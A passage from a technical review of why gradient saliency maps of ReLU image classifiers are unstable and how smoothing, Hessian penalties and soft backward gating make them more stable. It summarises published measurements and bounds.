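The penalty depends on the gradient of every hidden unit, which is slow to compute by backpropagation. A faster method is to freeze the units' on and off states, which makes the network affine. The derivative of each unit with respect to a pixel is then the difference between the unit's values for an image with only that pixel set to 1 and for an all-zero image. This cut the time for one training step from 312 to 27 milliseconds. Using only three randomly chosen pixels per step cut it further to 3 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 for ordinary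 training.

| Training | Accuracy | Regions containing the 10,000 digits | Median distance | Median distance for a single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 |
| Penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.0530 |
| Penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.1593 |

Lee and colleagues summarise the distances as about ten times larger at the same accuracy, and about thirty times larger when accuracy falls by one percentage point. These factors fit the single-pixel distances, but the median straight-line distance grew about 15 and 50 times, respectively. Even so, the enlarged straight-line distance is equivalent to changing one pixel by at most 8 grey levels, and nearly all digits still have a region of their own at 98% accuracy.

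The benefit was much smaller for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Lee and colleagues used an 18-layer ResNet and images with about 270,000 input values, too many to calculate the distances, so they measured how much the gradient of the correct class score changed when each value could move by up to 8/256. For each of 1,024 test images, they tried 8,000 random changes and also searched for the change with the largest effect using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the most successful candidates. They could not use gradient ascent for this search because the gradient of the score is constant inside a linear region, so its derivative is zero.

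The penalty lowered the median of both the average and the worst change by only about 6%. The largest change found for any image fell by 29%, and accuracy stayed at about 81%. The effect may have been modest partly because the penalty was weak. Its weight was 0.001, compared with 2 for MNIST, because stronger penalties made the classifier noticeably less accurate. The worst changes altered the predicted class for only 42 of the 1,024 images in the ordinary network and 40 in the penalised one.

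### The size of the jump at a border

The distance formula has a blind spot. The jump at a border also depends on s, the rate at which the network's output responds to the unit that switches, and |z|/‖∇z‖ does not contain s. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + s·max(0, x₂ − 1)

At x₂ = 1.001, the nearest kink is 0.001 away for any value of s. Crossing it changes the gradient from (2, s) to (2, 0). This change would be unnoticeable in a saliency map if s = 0.01, but with s = 20, x₂ would go from being the most important feature to being irrelevant.

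Counting paths gives an estimate of how much the gradient jumps at a border in a random network. If 150 of the 300 units in a layer are on, about 1/150 of the active paths run through any one of them. Because the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, switching off one unit typically changes the gradient by √(1/150), or about 8% of its length. Crossing one border therefore changes the gradient only slightly in a wide random network, and turning one saliency map into an unrelated one takes many crossings. In the small network for the maximum, one crossing is enough. Training can concentrate the gradient in fewer units, which makes some jumps larger than this estimate and others smaller.

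A switch can leave the gradient unchanged, as in Stargalla and colleagues' example, but this is rare. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, show that in a random network it happens only if an entire later layer is off, which is extremely unlikely for wide layers. They also counted switches and kinks along lines between data points, before and after training. The two counts were equal in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements. The six exceptions came from one trained network in which a switch changed the slope by only about a billionth of its size, too little for their test to detect. Almost every border is therefore a true kink, though the jump in the gradient can be negligible.

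### One explanation for each region

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents the constant gradient within a region as a solution to inconsistent explanations. Its method, OpenBox, turns a piecewise-linear network into a list of linear classifiers, one for each region. For a given input, OpenBox reports the weights of that region's classifier, which are the gradients of the class scores before softmax. It also lists the inequalities that define the region, so a user can see which features keep the input inside it.

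The explanation is exact because the linear classifier makes the same predictions as the network throughout the region. Chu and colleagues also call it consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, but they prove only that all inputs in the same region get the same explanation.

They tested this on two pairs of categories from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing: ankle boots against bags, and coats against pullovers. For 600 test images from each pair, they compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. The similarity was 1 for about half of the images. LIME, which fits a separate simple model around each input, scored lower for every image.

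The networks in this test had only 10 hidden units, which allow 1,024 on-off patterns. Chu and colleagues found 78 patterns in one network and 23 in the other. Many images therefore had to share a region. Lee and colleagues' MNIST network had 1,200 hidden units, and no two of the 10,000 test digits shared a region, so the guarantee would not apply to any pair of them.

It also does not limit how much the explanation can change across a border. For the inputs A and B of the maximum, OpenBox would give the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that nearest neighbours can lie in different regions and that their explanations may then differ. One reason they gave for developing OpenBox was Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that indistinguishable images can get very different explanations. OpenBox has the same problem whenever two such images are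 separated by a border where the weights jump by a large amount.

Fewer regions do help. When Chu and colleagues required weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, the number of patterns fell from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, with no loss of test accuracy. For coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, it fell only from 23 to 18.

### Where training moves the kinks

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) measure the density of kinks around the data. They add a little random noise to the biases, which shifts the borders slightly, and average the results. A unit contributes most when its z is close to zero and its gradient is long, so the measure depends on the same two quantities as the distance formula.

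Patel and Montúfar trained a network on 1,000 MNIST digits for much longer than it needed to learn them. Late in training, the density of kinks near the data fell, and the network became more robust to adversarial examples. This agrees with earlier experiments by Humayun and colleagues, in which kinks moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Patel and Montúfar's network started from weights twice the usual size, and they note that the course of training can be more complicated in other settings.

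Özkan and Hirsch found a similar shift on medical data. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements of the cell nuclei. They counted the switches along straight lines between pairs of patients not in the training data. Before training, a line between two malignant cases crossed about 46 borders, and a line between a malignant and a benign case crossed about 71.

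| Line between | Change in borders crossed after training |
|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24% |
| Two benign cases | −23% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +19% |
| Two random points unrelated to the data | −4% |

Each of the first three changes had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. In a network with three hidden layers, the effect was strongest in the last layer, where lines between malignant cases crossed 48% fewer borders and lines between the two classes crossed 31% more.

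After training, two similar cases of the same class are likely to have fewer kinks between them, so their explanations may be more stable. But explanations may be less stable near the decision boundary, where a doctor would probably most want to know the reasons. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small dataset and from lines between different patients instead of repeated measurements of the same patient. The kink counts also don't measure how much the gradient jumps at each kink.

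*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that training data tend to lie in regions with more neighbours, and therefore more borders, than average. The reason is still unclear, but the result does not suggest that training leaves the data in large regions with few kinks nearby.

The training task also affects how many linear regions a network has. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted the regions on a flat slice through three images from different classes in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier with 88% accuracy divided the slice into 12,817 regions. A network trained with SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture, had 4,297 regions and 84% accuracy. The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, where the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80% accuracy, and the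 SimCLR network had 8,080 regions and 76% accuracy. Each slice includes the space between the three classes, where Özkan and Hirsch found that training adds kinks.

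## Photographs with barely visible noise

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much the saliency maps of real photographs change when a little noise is added. The number of kinks near an image does not measure this change. Their paper first appeared in 2017, with the final version following in 2019. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* as the first demonstration that minor changes to an image can greatly alter its explanation.

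### Random noise on 512 photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues drew 512 photographs at random from the ImageNet test images that SqueezeNet, a small ReLU network, classified correctly. They then raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, choosing the direction at random. This change is barely visible, at about 3% of the usual range of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

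They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, comparing each method's maps before and after adding the noise. DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP, passes scores backwards in proportion to how far each unit's output differs from its output for a reference image. For every method, they took the absolute values in each map and divided them by their total, so that only the relative importance of the pixels counted.

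The similarity of two maps was measured in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares how the maps rank all the pixels, and is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The top-1,000 overlap is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common.

With noise of ±8, the average overlap was below 30% for all three methods, so most of the top 1,000 pixels changed, and the rank correlation fell too. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size, has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. An overlap near 30% is still many times what chance would produce.

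Changes of the same size had larger effects when Ghorbani and colleagues chose them deliberately to disturb the maps. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to disturb. CIFAR-10 photographs were less affected than ImageNet photographs, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to their having fewer pixels. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the CIFAR-10 network had a different architecture. The overlap for CIFAR-10 was also measured on the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, where chance alone gives about 10%.

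Noise of ±8 is large compared with the distances to the nearest border that Lee and colleagues measured. In their MNIST network, it would typically move a digit towards or away from that border by about 0.03, or 50 times the median distance. Nobody measured these distances for SqueezeNet, but it has far more ReLU units than the 1,200 in the MNIST network. The experiment therefore almost certainly compares gradients at inputs separated by a great many borders, and it does not show the effect of a single jump.

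### The Hessian and high dimension

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of the maps with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If S is the class score and δ is a small change to the image, then

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H·δ

where H is the Hessian at x, which is zero for a linear model. Their simplest example of a nonlinear model is S = g(w·x), a single weighted sum followed by a smooth curve g. The score of every feature then changes by the same relative amount:

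(w·δ)·g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

The effect of high dimension on w·δ depends on how the pixel changes are chosen. Suppose w has length 1, its d entries are equal in size, and each pixel value changes by ε. If all the changes push the weighted sum in the same direction, w·δ is ε·√d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388; for a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. But if the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out, and w·δ is typically about ε for any number of pixels. In this model, high dimension helps to explain why deliberately chosen changes have a larger effect than random ones, but it does not explain the effect of random noise.

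Another weakness of the example is that the model's map never changes under the normalised scores that Ghorbani and colleagues used. Every feature's score changes by the same factor, so dividing by the total cancels the change. For the pattern to change, the model needs at least two units with different weights, so that noise can alter how much each contributes to the gradient.

The larger problem with the formula is that SqueezeNet is a ReLU network. Its class score before softmax is affine within each linear region, so the score's Hessian is zero everywhere except on the boundaries between regions, where it does not exist. The formula therefore predicts that a small change to the image leaves the gradient unchanged. The whole difference between the gradient maps in the experiment comes from crossing these boundaries, which the formula leaves out.

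Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge the zero derivative in a footnote and replace ReLU with softplus where they need second derivatives. The Hessian account therefore describes a smooth approximation of the network. Even for this approximation, the Hessian at one image can be a poor predictor of how much the gradient changes nearby. For example, softplus with β = 10,000 closely approximates a single ReLU. Its second derivative is practically zero at z = −0.01, yet its slope rises from about 0 there to about 1 at z = 0.01. A reliable bound has to consider the curvature along the whole path between two images.

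The smooth approximation helps explain why the maps can change so much while the prediction does not. Ghorbani and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with softplus, which left its accuracy at 73%. For 1,000 images, they compared the direction in which the gradient changes fastest with the direction in which the class score changes fastest. They report that the two can be at right angles. The two directions always coincide in the model with a single weighted sum.

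### Comparing two maps

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct for both photographs. Whether someone would draw different conclusions from the two maps depends on how the maps are compared. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the maps' global shape, although small pockets of high scores were sensitive to it. Of their three measures, the distance that the map's centre of mass moved agreed best with the change that people perceive.

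A row of six pixels shows how two saliency maps can have a low overlap but a similar shape. Suppose the scores are (9, 5, 8, 4, 1, 0) before the noise and (5, 9, 4, 8, 0, 1) after it, so each pixel has swapped scores with a neighbour.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap of the top two pixels | 0% |
| Rank correlation | 0.49 |
| Movement of the centre of mass | 0.33 pixels |
| Averages of neighbouring pairs | (7, 6, 0.5) in both maps |

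Both maps indicate that the same part of the picture matters, but someone using them to pick out individual pixels would choose entirely different ones from each map.

Repetto and colleagues argue that two maps should count as similar if they highlight neighbouring pixels, since these probably belong to the same object. Their measure compares the density of high scores in each neighbourhood. They tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on three collections of medical images altered with speckle noise, JPEG compression and reduced contrast. Some methods kept the highlighted regions in place, while others preserved the scores of individual pixels, so the best method depended on the measure.

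The scale of the scores also affects some measures of stability. Sengupta and colleagues define an index of reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small random disturbances. If Δ is 1, the index is 0.5. Dividing all the scores by 100 raises it to 0.99, although the saliency map would look the same on a screen. Such an index is useful for comparing two methods only if their scores are on a common scale. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also warns that measures based on the size of the scores can make explanations look stable when they are substantially unstable, though it studies repeated explanations of the same decision, without noise in the input.

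The experiments of Myana and colleagues show how much this can matter. For 100 ImageNet photographs, they made 50 copies each with uniform random noise and recorded the max-sensitivity. They also report the relative input stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image. Lower values are better for both. For the ReLU network ResNet101, the results were:

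| Method | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.14 | 102 |
| Myana and colleagues' method | 0.00009 | 1.07 |

SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as integrated gradients by the first measure, but less than a third as stable by the second, which adjusts for the size of the map. One likely reason is that averaging cancels gradients with opposite signs, which shrinks the whole map and makes a given change larger relative to it. The new method, a variant of integrated gradients, is the most stable of the three by both measures. It is about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients by the first and 28 times as stable by the second.

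### Measurements on newer networks

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the older finding that small random changes can strongly alter gradient maps. They use different measures and amounts of noise, so they do not reproduce the exact figure reported earlier. They also do not confirm that integrated gradients are generally more stable than the plain gradient.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, testing 13 methods on eight image classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One classifier, ResNet-50, was a convolutional network. The others were vision transformers or hybrids, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them through a mechanism called attention. For each photograph, they made three noisy copies and recorded the max-sensitivity. They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which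 removes most of the problem of scale.

| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.69 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| Swin-B | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 0.30 |

The plain gradient was less stable on the transformers and hybrids than on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad reduced the plain gradient's max-sensitivity by a factor of about two to four on all eight networks. Integrated gradients were more stable than the plain gradient on only two networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. Ghorbani and colleagues ranked the methods by their resistance to deliberately chosen changes, so this result does not directly contradict theirs.

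These averages come from a single random seed, and a few photographs can dominate them. Nishankar and colleagues looked more closely at Grad-CAM++, which scores coarse patches of the image using the network's last layers. On 100 photographs with ViT-B/16, its median max-sensitivity was 2.0, but its mean was 18.1 and its worst value was 523. Attention rollout, which follows the attention between patches, was the most stable method on that network, with a score of 0.09. But its maps were nearly flat and did not single out the object, so noise had little to disturb.

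*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) measures robustness by mathematical guarantees instead of samples of noise. By this measure, gradient-based methods did about as poorly on ViT-B/16 as on convolutional networks, so the large gap in the table may not be a general fact about transformers.

Another problem is that noise can change the prediction, in which case the explanation should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore keeps only pairs of images for which the most probable class stays the same. Its noise is clearly visible, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times that of Ghorbani and colleagues. On ImageNet, 70% to 73% of the pairs passed the filter.

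They score each pair of maps by the average of three numbers: the structural similarity, the rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the number of shared top-100 values divided by the number that are in either top 100. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives these scores for ImageNet photographs with noise:

| Method | Lowest and highest score among four networks |
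|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.82–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61–0.77 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.57–0.63 |
| LIME | 0.47–0.57 |

Grad-CAM, the simpler predecessor of Grad-CAM++, has an advantage here because it computes a coarse grid of scores and then enlarges it to the size of the image. This makes the map smooth, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores.

The combined score also hides the kind of failure that Ghorbani and colleagues found. Two maps with perfect structural similarity and the same rank order, but no top-100 values in common, would score 0.67 if such maps could exist. Integrated gradients scored 0.64 on ResNet-50, which does not guarantee any overlap among the top values. The score of 0.77 on ViT-B/16 is possible only if the top-100 overlap averages at least 0.30.

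Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found integrated gradients more stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, while Nishankar and colleagues found the reverse. The studies differ in the measure, the noise and the filter, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

The benchmark also gives lower scores for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, the opposite of the older result. The CIFAR-10 scores for integrated gradients with noise are between 0.38 and 0.47. But Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels and used networks trained on ImageNet. The inputs therefore had as many pixels as the ImageNet photographs, so the comparison does not measure the effect of dimension.

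The benchmark may contain a processing error. For JPEG compression at quality 40, fewer than 0.1% of the ImageNet pairs kept their predicted class, although compression of this strength normally changes few predictions.

Myana and colleagues also tested four networks with smooth activations. The max-sensitivity of integrated gradients was 0.35, 0.47, 0.64 and 0.66 for these networks, compared with 0.69 for ResNet101. The networks also differ from ResNet101 in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kinks. Still, a network without kinks can have saliency maps almost as unstable as ResNet101's under noise of this size.

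## Image classifiers with the kinks smoothed out

A network made only of smooth units has no kinks, so its gradient explanation is continuous. The usual smooth replacement for ReLU is softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, where a larger β means a sharper bend. If we write the maximum of two numbers as x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂), its gradient scores are

R₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂)))

R₂ = 1 − R₁

For A = (1.01, 1.00) and B = (1.00, 1.01), this gives:

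| β | Scores at A | Scores at B | Output at A | Largest variation ratio for any pair of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 1.698 | 0.7 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 1.013 | 71 |
| 1,000 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 1.010 | 707 |

The scores pass smoothly through (0.5, 0.5) at the tie for every β, but with β = 1,000 they still reverse almost completely between A and B. About 90% of the change happens as the gap x₁ − x₂ goes from −0.003 to 0.003, and A and B lie on opposite sides of that range.

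The scores for β = 1 are stable, but they describe a function that approximates the maximum poorly. At A, the true maximum is 1.01, but the softplus version returns 1.70. The error is largest at the tie, where it equals ln(2)/β, so a smaller β makes it larger.

### Curvature and the surface of equal output

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found that barely visible changes to an image could drastically alter its saliency map while the network's outputs stayed nearly constant. This happened even with LRP. Their geometric explanation applies to gradient saliency maps.

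Inputs that share an output form a surface, or a curve if there are only two input features, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface because moving along the surface doesn't change the output. When an image changes but its output doesn't, the image moves along the surface, and the gradient's direction turns only as fast as the surface bends. Curvature is the angle by which that direction turns per unit of distance along the surface.

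For the maximum, the contour for an output of 1.01 is two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1.01, 1.01), with A on one line and B on the other. The perpendicular to the contour turns by 90 degrees at this corner, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds off the corner. The curvature is then highest at the tie, at about 0.71β, which gives the corner a radius of 1.4 for β = 1 and 0.0014 for β = 1,000.

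Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for networks with softplus units. Let n be the gradient divided by its own length, and let p and q be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ·d ≤ β·C·d

where κ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The gradient must also stay longer than some positive minimum. The proof starts from the second derivative of softplus, which is never more than β/4. Together with the weights, this limits how fast the gradient can change, and therefore how sharply the surface can bend. Adding up the turns along the path gives the bound.

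The distance d is measured along the surface, so it can be much longer than the straight-line distance between the two images. If the surface is folded, two images that look the same may be far apart along it, and the theorem allows their gradients to differ a lot.

The bound is also loose when β is large. Between A and B it is 0.01 for β = 1, which is almost exactly the true change. For β = 1,000 it is about 13, although two vectors of length one can't be more than 2 apart. The bound is infinite for ReLU, which is the limit of softplus as β grows.

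### Smoothing only the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues propose keeping the ReLU network for predictions and computing the explanation from a copy with the same weights but softplus units. They call this β-smoothing and find that a β of about one works well. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the image, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies. In their tests, both methods made saliency maps considerably harder to disturb, by similar amounts.

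For a single ReLU unit, max(0, w·x), they prove that the two methods are the same. The unit's gradient is w when it is on and zero when it is off, so the average over noisy inputs is w times the probability that the unit is on. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve very close to the normal one, this probability is exactly the slope of a softplus. Noise with standard deviation σ corresponds to

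β ≈ 1.74/(σ‖w‖)

The ReLU unit in x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) has weights (1, −1), which have length √2, so noise of σ = 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 12. Both methods then give x₁ a score of 0.53 at A.

The theorem holds only for one layer. In a deep network, β is the same for every unit, but the noise it corresponds to depends on the length of the unit's weight vector. Noise in the image also reaches later units through earlier ones, so it affects many of them together, while softplus smooths each unit separately. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that the two methods give visually similar maps for deeper networks, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

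Their main test network, VGG-16, also contains max-pooling units. Replacing ReLU with softplus doesn't remove the kinks in those units, so even a β-smoothed map can still jump when a different pixel or patch gives a unit its largest input.

### Training for stable explanations

β-smoothing explains a network that doesn't make the predictions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* avoids this by changing how the network is trained. The theory behind it is more general than the curvature bound, because it also covers inputs with different outputs. The change in the gradient between two inputs is at most the length of a path between them times the largest size of the Hessian. For a single softplus unit, the Hessian's size is at most ‖w‖²·β/4. For a deep network the bound involves the weights of all layers.

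This suggests three ways of making the gradient more stable:

- Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step.
- Softplus units with a small β replace the ReLU units from the start of training.
- A penalty on the squared size of the Hessian becomes part of the training loss.

The Hessian of a network for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 rows, one for each input value, and computing all of them would take 3,072 backward passes. The paper's penalty instead uses the Hessian's product with a random vector, which takes only one extra backward pass. On average, the squared length of this product equals the sum of the Hessian's squared entries, and a single random vector per image gives a relative error of only about 6%. The penalty can't be used with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but Lee and colleagues' penalty for enlarging linear regions can.

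The experiments used a small convolutional network. The paper added normally distributed noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, 1% or 2.5% of the range of pixel values, and calculated the correlation between the gradient maps with and without noise. These are some of the results:

| Network | Accuracy | Correlation, 0.5% noise | 1% noise | 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
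| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay | 88.6% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| ReLU, ten times as much weight decay | 86.1% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Softplus (β = 5), moderate weight decay | 88.8% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Softplus (β = 1), moderate weight decay | 86.8% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Softplus (β = 5), moderate weight decay, weak Hessian penalty | 88.3% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
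| The same with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.4% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Stability could be improved up to a point with little or no loss of accuracy. Moderate weight decay raised both accuracy and correlation, and the weak Hessian penalty raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.73 while lowering accuracy by half a percentage point. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy further. With the strongest, which isn't in the table, accuracy was 82.1%, and the correlation had barely improved further, to 0.91.

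Smoothing the units helped most against the weakest noise. Without weight decay, softplus with β = 10 raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.81 at 0.5% noise, but only from 0.32 to 0.34 at 2.5%. We would expect this, because rounding off a kink makes no difference to two inputs that lie well outside the bend. Kinks were also not decisive at this scale, since ReLU with strong weight decay was about as stable as softplus with β = 1, at nearly the same accuracy. All of these networks still had kinks, because every version kept two max-pooling layers.

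The effect of β depends on the scale of the weights. Softplus with β = 1, applied to 100z and then divided by 100, is the same function as softplus with β = 100. Training could therefore undo the smoothing by enlarging some weights and shrinking others. The paper found that this did not happen, because the weights stayed similar in size for different values of β.

Other explanation methods benefited too. At 2.5% noise, the network with softplus (β = 10), weight decay and a weak Hessian penalty gave these correlations:

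| Method | Original ReLU network | Network trained for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient×input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

LRP starts out much more stable than the other methods, but part of that stability may come from a weakness of the z⁺ rule, which this study used for every layer except the first. Sixt and colleagues found that with this rule, the map barely depends on the later layers of a deep network.

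### A bound for networks that keep their kinks

Weight decay also made the ReLU networks more stable, although a bound based on β is infinite for them. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* extends the theory to ReLU by treating its second derivative as a spike at zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. The spike has no width, infinite height and an area of one. The change in the gradient along a path is the integral of the Hessian, which is finite because each spike has a finite area.

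The paper's example is

g(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x)

with w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (0.71, −0.71). Take a path of constant output that starts where only the w₂ unit is on and ends where only the w₁ unit is on. On the way, the w₁ unit switches on and then the w₂ unit switches off. The gradient goes from (0.71, −0.71) to (1.41, 0) and then to (0.71, 0.71). Each spike on the path adds or removes the weights of one unit, and the integral gives exactly the right total.

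By the theorem, a deep network's gradient changes by at most √N·P along a path of constant output that crosses N kinks. Here P is the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, with size measured as the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

This bound is loose. The gradient of a ReLU network has length at most P, so two gradients can never differ by more than 2P, and the theorem adds nothing once the path crosses four kinks. In Lee and colleagues' MNIST network, a change of a few grey levels could cross far more than four.

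The bound also does not explain why weight decay raised the correlations. Halving every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases divides every gradient, and every difference between gradients, by eight. The correlations stay the same because they do not depend on scale. Weight decay must therefore have changed the pattern of the gradients as well as their size.

### The gap between the smoothed explanation and the model

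Measuring the cost of smoothing requires some standard of faithfulness. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* uses the gradient of the original network, f, as the standard. If an explanation method implicitly replaces f with a smoother function f̃, the paper defines the explanation gap as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

over the data. For the maximum at A, the squared difference is 0.49 with β = 1, 0.14 with β = 100 and practically zero with β = 1,000. At (5, 0.1), far from the tie, it is only about 0.0001 even with β = 1. The gap is therefore concentrated near the kinks, which is also where smoothing is useful. In an image classifier, where most inputs lie close to many kinks, this does not limit the damage much.

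For most explanation methods nobody knows f̃, so the paper measures a substitute. It splits each map into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and calculates the average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. The measured gap is the difference between this average for the method's map and for the plain gradient map. The paper trained two versions of a convolutional network on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished categories, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. The figures below are in units of 0.0001:

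| Method | ReLU network: frequency | Gap | Softplus network (β = 0.9): frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On these figures, smoothing the network works better than smoothing the explanation. The softplus network's plain gradient is less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and its gap is zero because it is the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

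The substitute measure can miss large differences, though, because it compares one number per map, and that number doesn't change when a pattern moves to another part of the image. A map that highlighted the wrong corner of a photograph could have a gap of zero. The small gap for integrated gradients therefore shows that its maps are about as grainy as the gradient's, but not that they highlight the same pixels.

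Smoothing the network can also make its predictions less accurate. To allow comparison at the same level of performance, the networks in the paper were trained on Imagenette only until validation accuracy reached 60%. When they were trained for about 200 epochs instead, the smoother ones ended up less accurate. A network that can't use sharp, fine-grained features gives smoother explanations, but it may need those features to classify images accurately.

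When β is small, smoothing stabilizes gradient maps partly by removing information about the particular image. As β approaches zero, the slope of every softplus unit approaches a fixed number that doesn't depend on the image, so in the limit every image gets the same gradient map. Short of that limit, Dombrowski and colleagues report in their supplement that gradient maps for small β become more similar to those of LRP and other methods that modify backpropagation.

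### Softening only the backward pass

The method of Satkiewicz and colleagues, already applied to the maximum of two numbers, softens the hard gates of ReLU and max-pooling only in the backward pass, so it leaves the predictions and each unit's inputs unchanged. β-smoothing changes those inputs, because every softplus unit passes a slightly different output to the next layer than a ReLU would.

For a ReLU unit, the soft gate estimates how often the unit would be on for similar images. If the unit's input is normally distributed around z, the probability that it is positive rises smoothly with z. Units at −0.01 and 0.01 would each let about half of the signal through, whereas an ordinary ReLU would block it at −0.01 and let all of it through at 0.01. The estimate treats the units in a layer as independent, which is a strong assumption for neighbouring pixels.

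For ResNet50, softening made the maps more stable and improved the measures of faithfulness. Infidelity fell from 83.3 to 6.0. In mosaics of several photographs, the share of the scores that fell on images of the right class rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Across three networks, four pairs of methods and five measures, the soft version was better in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse in seven and not clearly different in the other seven.

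The two papers define faithfulness differently, so this result is compatible with the idea that smoothing reduces faithfulness. In a ReLU network, Satkiewicz and colleagues' method without softening gives the gradient, so any softening creates an explanation gap. Infidelity, by contrast, is lower when scores better predict the effects of larger changes, which the exact gradient can predict poorly, as in the striped function example.

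The soft maps also still depend on the class. The average similarity between a map for the chosen class and one for another class was only 0.06, though it varied widely between images. The method therefore avoids the main weakness that Sixt and colleagues found in the z⁺ rule.

### Adversarial training with blurred feature maps

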